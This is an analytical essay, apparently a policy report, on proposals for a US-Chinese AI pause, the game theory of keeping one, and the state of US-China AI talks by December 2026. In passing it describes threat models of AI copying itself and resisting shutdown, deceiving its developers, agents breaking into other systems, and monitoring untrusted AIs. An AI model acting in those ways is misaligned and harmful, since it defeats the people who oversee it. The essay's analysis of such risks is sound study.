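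In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed this explanation. The West learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

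MIRI can fairly answer that its draft includes the inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked, and that Pasechnik's case shows how much an informant can reveal. But the Soviet bioweapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and none of its leading scientists came forward until 14 years after the convention took effect. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice any large secret AI project. The Soviet case makes that expectation look optimistic, especially because a project in which AI did most of the research would need far fewer people.

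Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. They had ended theirs more than 20 years earlier. Inspections would have shown him this. Reassuring a country that its rival is complying matters as much as catching a cheat, and it is the best argument for the draft's long list of checks, even though none of them is certain to find a hidden data centre.

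### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A halt would also do harm even if everyone obeyed it. More capable AI might cure diseases and make people richer, and a delay of decades would deny those benefits to many people alive now. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and companies could keep building specialised ones. This reply is stronger now than in 2025, because a halt today would preserve much better models. But those models are also more dangerous, and nobody knows how many of the greatest benefits depend on the general-purpose systems that the treaty would forbid.

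The treaty would also give governments new powers to track researchers and decide what they may study. Scher acknowledges that a government could use these powers to suppress legitimate science or persecute its opponents. He and his colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is fair if someone is about to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, but if superintelligence is still far away, the new powers would be the more immediate threat to freedom.

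Most other countries would have little say. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect when the Executive Council agrees on it, and the remaining members may only make recommendations. The United States and China could thus rewrite the rules for everyone. They could add members to the council, but the draft does not require them to.

The two superpowers would also decide when to end the halt, as the treaty has no expiry date and doesn't specify the conditions for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years solving problems of AI safety and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project that the whole world can monitor. Since both superpowers must agree to loosen the rules, either could prolong the halt for its own reasons. A fixed date would prevent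 that, but it might arrive before the research was finished. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years could still reduce the danger substantially compared with the current race.

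## A timed US-Chinese pause: Plan A and how long it could hold

Plan A, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026, centres on a five-year pause. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story, like the group's *AI 2027*, but as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent a race to superintelligence. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The two countries pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

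### What the years from 2029 to 2040 are for

At the start of the story, the American government wants to slow down after several scares from new AI models, but fears that China would use the time to overtake it. The president therefore proposes common rules. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the Americans in the story make only good decisions, while every other government behaves as it probably would, including by cheating. Larsen and colleagues think China would plausibly accept, because it shares some of the American fears and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

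Under Plan A, as in MIRI's draft treaty, the US and Chinese governments register their chips and gather nearly all of them in data centres that both can inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies stop training new models while the governments negotiate. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two countries raise together. Private companies still build and sell the models, but they must publish their algorithms and open their research to outsiders, a rule called total research transparency. The models' weights stay secret so that nobody can run a copy without the safeguards.

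Under Plan A, AI matches top human experts in every field by 2035, and the ceiling on its capabilities stops rising. Billions of AIs then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Because the plan doesn't assume that these AIs are honest, they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Life outside the data centres changes very quickly. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published a long interview with Kokotajlo, report that only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, and that a "citizens' dividend" supports the rest.

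Around 2040, if researchers are very confident in the AIs, governments give the AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. The AIs then develop superintelligence. The date is a guess, and Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment.

But Plan A doesn't call for waiting decades, as MIRI might. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an agreement has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is nearly 7% a year, and an agreement would have a one-in-four chance of lasting 20 years. The paper's author also sees a risk of about 20% that a secret project would overtake the official ones or be on its way to doing so. These figures are judgements, and *Additional research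 for Plan A* reports that the team's intuitions about secret projects differed. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen and colleagues concede that people should prefer a complete halt if they expect an agreement to be stable and doubt that more capable AI would help with safety.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Plan A stops AI capabilities from advancing beyond their 2035 level but lets chip production continue. This is reasonable because inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas, and because a company with plenty of compute can use safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in words people can read. But the growing stock of chips becomes dangerous if the agreement fails. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares it to fuel piled up beside a fire.

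Using the plan's figures, Davidson calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, responds to a similar worry with a test that any pause must pass. Gan imagines a leader and a follower who is six months behind. Both stop, and then the follower secretly restarts. The agreement is at risk if the follower can catch up before the leader notices and responds.

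The follower advances by doing its own research, which speeds up as it gets more compute, and by copying what the leader has already done. Its monthly progress is *own research + δ × gap*, where δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying (10.6% in Gan's main example). Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but there is less to copy as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap even though the leader has stopped advancing.

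Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause and that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research doubles in speed each year. The leader's capability lead stays the same during the pause, but its time to react shrinks. A breakout that would take 12 months at the start would take 8.6 months after one year of honest compliance and 5.7 months after two.

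### The 6.89-month window

To find out when the time becomes too short, Gan compares what each country gets from four outcomes and what it would pay to catch a cheat. The main quantities are:

- *C*, the payoff when both countries keep the pause
- *R*, the payoff when both race
- *T*, the payoff from a breakout that the rival doesn't answer in time
- *w*, the response window in months, which is the catch-up time minus the time the rival needs to restart its own programme
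- *m*, the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout under way
- *η*, what each country pays per unit of monitoring

If m is the level of monitoring and w is the time available to respond, inspectors catch a breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country that cheats gets T if it isn't caught in time, and otherwise ends up in an ordinary race and gets R. If it would get C by keeping to the pause, cheating stops being worthwhile when m is at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] measures the temptation to cheat. Under this deterrence bound, halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring required.

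A country will also refuse monitoring if the burden exceeds what it gains by avoiding a race. This participation bound limits m to at most (C − R)/η. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least ξη/(C − R), which Gan calls the critical window.

In his main example, survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of the future is worth another 4. The two would share control equally unless one broke out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

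- Both pause: C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Both race: R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Unanswered breakout: T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

The temptation, ξ, is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With η set at 27, neither country will choose a rate above 1.5/27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month, or one every 18 months. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window of 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
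|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They start to prefer racing at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months.

Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Few presidents would sign an agreement with those odds, so the date is generous in this respect. Cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would buy in this example.

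### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
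| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
| Full-speed progress to expert-level AI takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

How long the pause could hold depends mostly on the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, and hardly at all on the speed of AI progress. Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both sides would give up more to keep it. An agreement between close rivals is harder to sustain. A follower with the leader's compute could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which would leave the leader too little time from the first day of the pause.

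A more dangerous race doesn't necessarily make a pause easier to hold. When Gan replaces his mild risks with ones based on the AI Futures Project's figures, a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research eventually lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable, but the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

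Gan acknowledges that no evidence establishes the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. The date of month 18.9 depends on them, though the finding that a pause becomes harder to police as compute grows does not. The date also depends on the assumption that a country loses something decisive once its rival passes the frozen frontier. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that stayed paused for the full three years would be overtaken, yet still reach expert-level AI first after restarting.

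### How the test applies to Plan A

Gan's pause lasts three years and begins when AI can automate programming, while Plan A's lasts five years and begins much later, when AI reaches the level of top experts. Several other features of Plan A also affect the result.

Compute grows more slowly in Plan A than Gan assumes. He has it quadrupling every year, while a forecast from the plan's authors, quoted by Forethought, works out at roughly 25% to 100% a year between 2034 and 2040. If a breakout becomes decisive after making as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in a year, Gan's formula for two equally capable countries lets the pause hold for 12 months at his growth rate. It would hold for about 22 months with growth of 100% a year, and for about 60 with growth of 25%, just long enough for Plan A. Governments that wanted the pause to last could therefore limit chip production as well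 as model training.

Monitoring may also cost less than Gan assumes. In his example, it uses up more than half the gain from cooperating on the first day. Kokotajlo estimates that the equipment would add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, which is tiny compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe. However, neither figure includes the harm from revealing secrets to a rival, which has often been a bigger obstacle to arms control than the expense of monitoring.

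Other features of Plan A make the test harder to pass. By 2035 China has nearly caught up, so neither country has a comfortable lead. Plan A forecasts that at that stage only two months would separate expert AI from superintelligence if nobody held back. If a breakout became decisive in those two months, Gan's formula would allow an agreement to begin only if monitoring cost less than 30% of what he assumes, and even then the window would keep shrinking.

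How quickly a government could cheat also depends on which chips it uses. A hidden stockpile should not grow much under Plan A, because inspectors follow every new chip from the factory. The fastest route would therefore be for a government to use its own inspected data centres for forbidden work, either by fooling the monitors or by throwing the inspectors out.

### Destroying the chips

The plan's remedy for that case is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement collapses, each country destroys its chips abroad so that its rival can't capture them. Each keeps a smaller stock of chips at home in "cold storage", which roughly restores the balance from before the agreement.

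This would strengthen deterrence by making getting caught worse. If a cheater who was caught got 0 instead of 1.0 in Gan's example, the critical window would fall from 6.9 months to 4.4, and the pause could hold until about month 31.

Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Late in the plan, inspectors might have only days to discover a breakout and destroy the data centres behind it. They would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the economy. The country that was cheated could easily end up worse off. Suppose the United States cheated in 2040, when it had 35% of the world's compute and China had 20%. If both destroyed their new data centres and fell back on cold storage, the United States would have 80% and China 8%, a ten-to-one advantage for the country that cheated.

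Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked the alarm.

Davidson's other, better suggestion is that the two countries freeze the number of chips and raise capabilities slowly through better algorithms. If that proved dangerous, they could add chips later, whereas a government that had built thousands of data centres would be very reluctant to demolish them. Plan A's response is that better algorithms leak to secret projects and that extra compute makes safer methods possible. Davidson accepts both points and isn't sure which approach is safer. According to the unofficial summary, Larsen himself thinks the chip build-up makes sense only if verification and the destruction of chips both work reliably, and nobody has shown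 that either would.

### How governments could lose the option

All this assumes that governments will still be able to pause when they decide to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 developments that might take away that ability and sorts them by how easily governments could undo them. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, and he judges the options by whether they would leave room for a treaty like MIRI's.

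| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less training; someone building a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releasing one; the release of AI that can survive and spread on its own |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; a society that depends on AI; geopolitical change, including war |
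| Possible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal to allow inspections; no credible punishment for cheats |

The dangerous models are probably the most serious item, because a government would have to watch every small cluster that could run them. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a handful to run it. Training also leaves many copies on many machines, and no known method can prove to another country that the owner has deleted them all. If a model could also copy itself and resist being shut down, even extreme measures might fail. Barnett mentions a RAND report that considers such measures, including setting off electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet.

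A war between the United States and China would end the diplomacy that a pause needs, while both militaries would be demanding better AI. A pause would also become harder to maintain, though more gradually, as more countries learned to develop AI. If five or ten countries could do so, some of them loyal to neither side, any one of them might refuse to join.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is for any of these. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they're sure a pause is necessary, by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking in a few places, developing monitoring equipment and exchanging information with their rivals. These steps cost little compared with a pause.

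Plan A would deliberately take some of the steps that Barnett fears. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop another that could do direct harm, and an AI as good as the best human researchers could surely give such help. Under the plan, companies would build billions of these AIs, publish the algorithms behind them and let other countries catch up. The plan's rationale is that human researchers probably could not solve alignment without such help, even in a decade. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces leaders to stop altogether, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

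### Too late or too early

Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will take over AI research completely by the end of 2028. On his view, there is an even chance that an agreement in 2029 would come after the most dangerous period had begun. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to prepare. American policy isn't moving toward such an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank. Plan A puts the chance of anything like its proposal happening at 5% to 20%.

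Kokotajlo proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. In Gan's example, four-fifths of the follower's progress came from copying. This gives the argument some support, but the figure follows from Gan's assumptions and was not measured.

A pause can also come too early. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that researchers might spend it studying kinds of AI that soon become obsolete, while political support runs out and chips accumulate. Its author gives a well-run ten-year slowdown a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for a crude slowdown that only caps compute and 20% for no slowdown. The 95% figure has to assume that the agreement survives, which the team doubts. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic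 and puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would replace the date with agreed triggers, such as unemployment above 25%. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept such a deal because they'd expect the triggers never to be met. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but Mowshowitz points out that people have already passed many supposed red lines for AI almost without noticing. Unemployment would also be a poor trigger if an AI escaped from a laboratory before it had taken many jobs.

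### Who gains from the pause

Davidson's second large worry is that China would gain too much. The United States has ten times as much compute as China before the agreement, but by 2040 it has less than twice as much. American companies would also have published their algorithms. If the agreement then broke down and nobody destroyed any chips, China could win the race, helped by its larger industry. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, but he judges that Plan A reduces the danger from AI by more than it increases the danger of a Chinese victory.

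Mowshowitz quotes other critics who expect Beijing to reject any deal that keeps China behind and Washington to reject any that lets it catch up. Larsen and colleagues are right that an offer of equality is China's best reason to sign. But in Gan's model, equality in capability leaves each side less time to respond to a breakout. Offering it would therefore make the pause harder to maintain, and the two governments would have to compensate with cheaper and faster monitoring or with fewer chips.

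### The danger in the restart

If development restarted in 2040, the world would have far more compute than it had in 2029, and both countries would be close to superintelligence. If either distrusted the other's intentions, it would have a strong reason to build it first.

In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year mutual pause is 7% if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by defending everyone against it. If both countries finish, the chance is 79%, mainly because the follower has done half as much safety research. In related runs where the leader pauses alone for a year and both countries then finish, the risk falls from 94% to 47% when the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. Plan A would have both sides publish their research throughout, so its risk should be closer to the lower figures, provided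 that the follower uses what the leader publishes.

Another hope behind Plan A is that trustworthy AIs will be enforcing the peace by 2040, and that either country could refuse to end the pause until then. That is a good answer if both governments believe the alignment problem is solved, but it's less clear what happens if only one does. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a real agreement should narrow what is left to bargaining and force, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to. Kokotajlo describes something looser, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, like the Americans and Soviets who planned the war against Germany together. That alliance had an enemy whose defeat both sides could recognise, and it broke up soon after they won.

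## What US-Chinese talks on AI had produced by December 2026

By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had published one sentence about nuclear weapons, promised each other a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and made several spoken statements about guardrails. Neither had accepted any limit on the AI it builds. The two governments had much less contact than in Plan A, where hundreds of their officials talk constantly.

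### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI risk when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said beforehand that they wanted to exchange views and were not negotiating an agreement. The delegations issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts suggest they had come to discuss different things. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

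In March 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations. In July, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Neither resolution is binding.

On 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in almost the same words. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, but China had not. Two months before Lima, China had also declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported.

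The Lima promise was easy to make because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither government had to change anything to keep it. It leaves a large gap, since AI can still interpret radar signals, estimate whether an attack is under way and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide could simply approve the recommendation without breaking the promise. No inspector could check compliance without seeing the most secret software either country owns. The promise is therefore good evidence that the two governments can agree on a principle when their interests coincide, but little evidence of whether they could agree on a limit that required them to give up something they valued.

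### AI joins the trade talks

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi that October in South Korea. Fortune (2025) reported that Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could work together, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. Stan (2026) reported that the two leaders discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing.

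Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Bessent had ruled out a pause. They met mainly to discuss trade but also talked about AI, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers that part in one sentence. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

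Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Some American coverage shortened that to the first AI dialogue, which overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva.

The choice of negotiators matters. The earlier talks in Geneva, between diplomats and security officials, led to nothing. Bessent and He Lifeng have direct access to their leaders and already meet regularly, since the New York meeting was their governments' eighth round of trade consultations. But neither runs an agency with much expertise on an escaped AI model. The two governments could also start trading concessions on AI safety for concessions on tariffs and chips, and a trade dispute, over soybeans for example, might then end the talks about superintelligence.

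### The White House and Chinese texts of September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the first day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the United Nations Security Council for shared rules. Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways to verify them, and then a global alert system. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts these proposals with what Trump wrote the next morning: that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and said that people must always keep AI under their control.

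The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed. The table compares the passages on AI, using the American wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
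| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that officials clearly negotiated them together. The most visible difference is the term they use for AI. Trump dislikes "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", by which his administration means AI in general, including today's chatbots. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text, published a day later, keeps the old one.

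Nobody has announced a superintelligence in the usual sense of the word, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could say that the model involved was not one and that there had been no "SI incident". The Chinese wording leaves less room for that excuse.

Neither government said what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

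American officials quickly made clear that they had conceded little. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump told reporters on 26 September that the United States would not slow down. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A week after the summit he was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, and pointed instead to a voluntary accord among six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

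Leopold Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expected an American lead to make a safety bargain possible. That requires the United States to still see something to gain from negotiating once it is ahead, but Trump treats the lead as a reason not to bargain.

### What an incident channel can and cannot do

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators in Beijing would have found a skilled intrusion from American computers, and many of them would have suspected an American intelligence agency. With a working channel, Washington could have told Beijing within hours that the intrusion was an accident, told the bank how the agents got in, and explained what OpenAI was doing to stop them, which might have prevented retaliation.

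For the warning to work, OpenAI must notice what its agents are doing and tell the American government. Officials must then decide to tell a rival about an American company's failure, and perhaps about an unreleased model. Finally, someone in Beijing must answer and believe them.

The hard part of warning another country about an accident is being believed, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose Chinese investigators think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to report 80% of real accidents and to pass off 20% of its attacks as accidents. A warning then raises the chance of an accident from 50% to 80%. If they expect Washington to pass off attacks as accidents as often as it reports real ones, the chance stays at 50%. If Washington also hands over the agents' activity records, and could fake them for only 5% of its attacks, the chance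 rises to 94%. A channel for sharing evidence is therefore much more useful than one that carries only assurances.

The channel would also make an incident more alarming if no warning came. On the same figures, the chance that the incident was an accident would then fall to 20%. If OpenAI were slow to report an accident to the US government, China would be more likely to mistake it for an attack than if the channel did not exist. Both countries therefore need laws or firm agreements that make their companies report serious incidents quickly, but the September texts do not mention companies.

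A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent for an agreement on AI than their 1963 hotline. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, so officials on both sides knew what they had to report. A similar agreement on AI might cover a model that attacks computers in the other country, or one that its developer can no longer shut down.

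Chernobyl shows the risk of relying on governments to report their own accidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. If an AI deceived its developers inside a Chinese laboratory, it would leave no such trace abroad, and American officials would learn of it only if Chinese officials knew and chose to tell them. Incidents of this kind are the easiest to hide, although they would reveal the most about the danger of losing control of AI.

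A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for about 12 hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders have often used silence to show displeasure. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour, and regular tests of the AI channel would at least show whether anyone was on duty.

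Even a perfect channel for reporting incidents would do very little to slow the race. It would not show either government how many chips the other was using or what it was training, so neither could be much surer that its rival was holding back. Honest and alarming reports could slow the race indirectly, because leaders who saw the same evidence might come to agree that the risk was higher than they had thought. But the American proposal covers only incidents that threaten national security, so many early warning signs inside laboratories might never reach the other government.

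### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to advance at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Using similar tests would make it easier for officials to agree later on what counts as a dangerous model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after the speech, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

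AI was not high on the American agenda at the Shenzhen summit. On the eve of the meeting, American officials said the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The summit was friendly in tone but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

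Trump and Xi met on 19 November and did discuss AI. Three accounts of what they agreed came out within two days:

- On the day itself, Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought some guardrails, at least at a minimal level, would be a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they hadn't got into definitions, as B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) reports from Reuters.
- On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).
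- Also on 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his remarks.

The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate more, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view, but describes a planned "action plan" for stable relations as something both sides agreed on.

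So the "joint guardrails" are an agreement to agree, with no text and, by Trump's own account, no definitions. Trump's position has changed, since he had refused to work with China on AI safety seven weeks earlier. But the change is limited. On the same day that he praised minimal guardrails, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his opposition to global regulation. He seems willing to make a private arrangement with Xi while refusing any international rules.

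If the two governments wrote down Bessent's military principle, it would go further than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision whether to use nuclear weapons. The rule Bessent described applies to every military decision in which AI plays a part. Its meaning depends on how a human must be "involved". It could require a human to approve each strike, or it could allow a human to release a swarm of drones and let them choose their own targets for the rest of the day. Both countries are developing weapons that would satisfy only the looser reading.

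It is uncertain whether the dialogue met by the November deadline. The leaders spoke on 19 November, within the deadline, and either government could call that conversation the promised exchange. But neither appears to have announced a separate meeting of specialists, or any exchange of testing methods, by early December. There was also no public sign that the channel had opened. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, and in November Bessent was still describing that agreement. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

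### How Chinese officials describe the danger

Roytburg points out that Xi's language in Washington closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and suggests that it let Beijing pose as the responsible party. But Beijing had been using the phrase for much longer. In October 2023, China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to always remain under human control. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a framework that described a future risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought risks China had never faced before, and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

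Chinese officials can mean at least two things by "control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) reports that Xi offered in September to work with the United States against the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which is about what people do with it. The same month, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published an essay about AI risk and social stability. His ministry protects the Party from enemies at home and abroad, so an official in his position will worry about AI that spreads rumours, helps protesters organise or puts millions of people out of work. Censorship and licensing can deal with much of this while Chinese companies keep building more capable models, so fear of unrest gives the government no particular reason to slow AI development.

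A November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The same fear motivates Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty.

Observers disagree about whether the article marks a change of policy. It is more specific than the usual phrase about human control, and editors at *Qiushi* would not print something so alarming if the leadership objected. The article appeared in the same month as the Shenzhen summit, when officials in both capitals were paying attention. But *Qiushi* publishes scholars and officials of very different ranks as well as Xi's speeches, and an article there can be part of a debate the Party has not settled.

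A change in policy would appear in government plans or rules, not only in a journal. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A government that feared an intelligence explosion might limit automated AI research or require its laboratories to report on it. China has announced no such limit. The 2024 framework also warned about AI seizing control, and Chinese companies kept building stronger models afterwards. So the article is probably a sign that the idea has become respectable in the Party, but not that it guides decisions yet.

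The article suggests that some people close to the Party believe in superintelligence, whereas the "fast follow" account of Chinese strategy assumes that Beijing's planners do not. A cynic would add that China gives up very little by warning about an intelligence explosion, since the Americans are closer to one and would have to slow down more.

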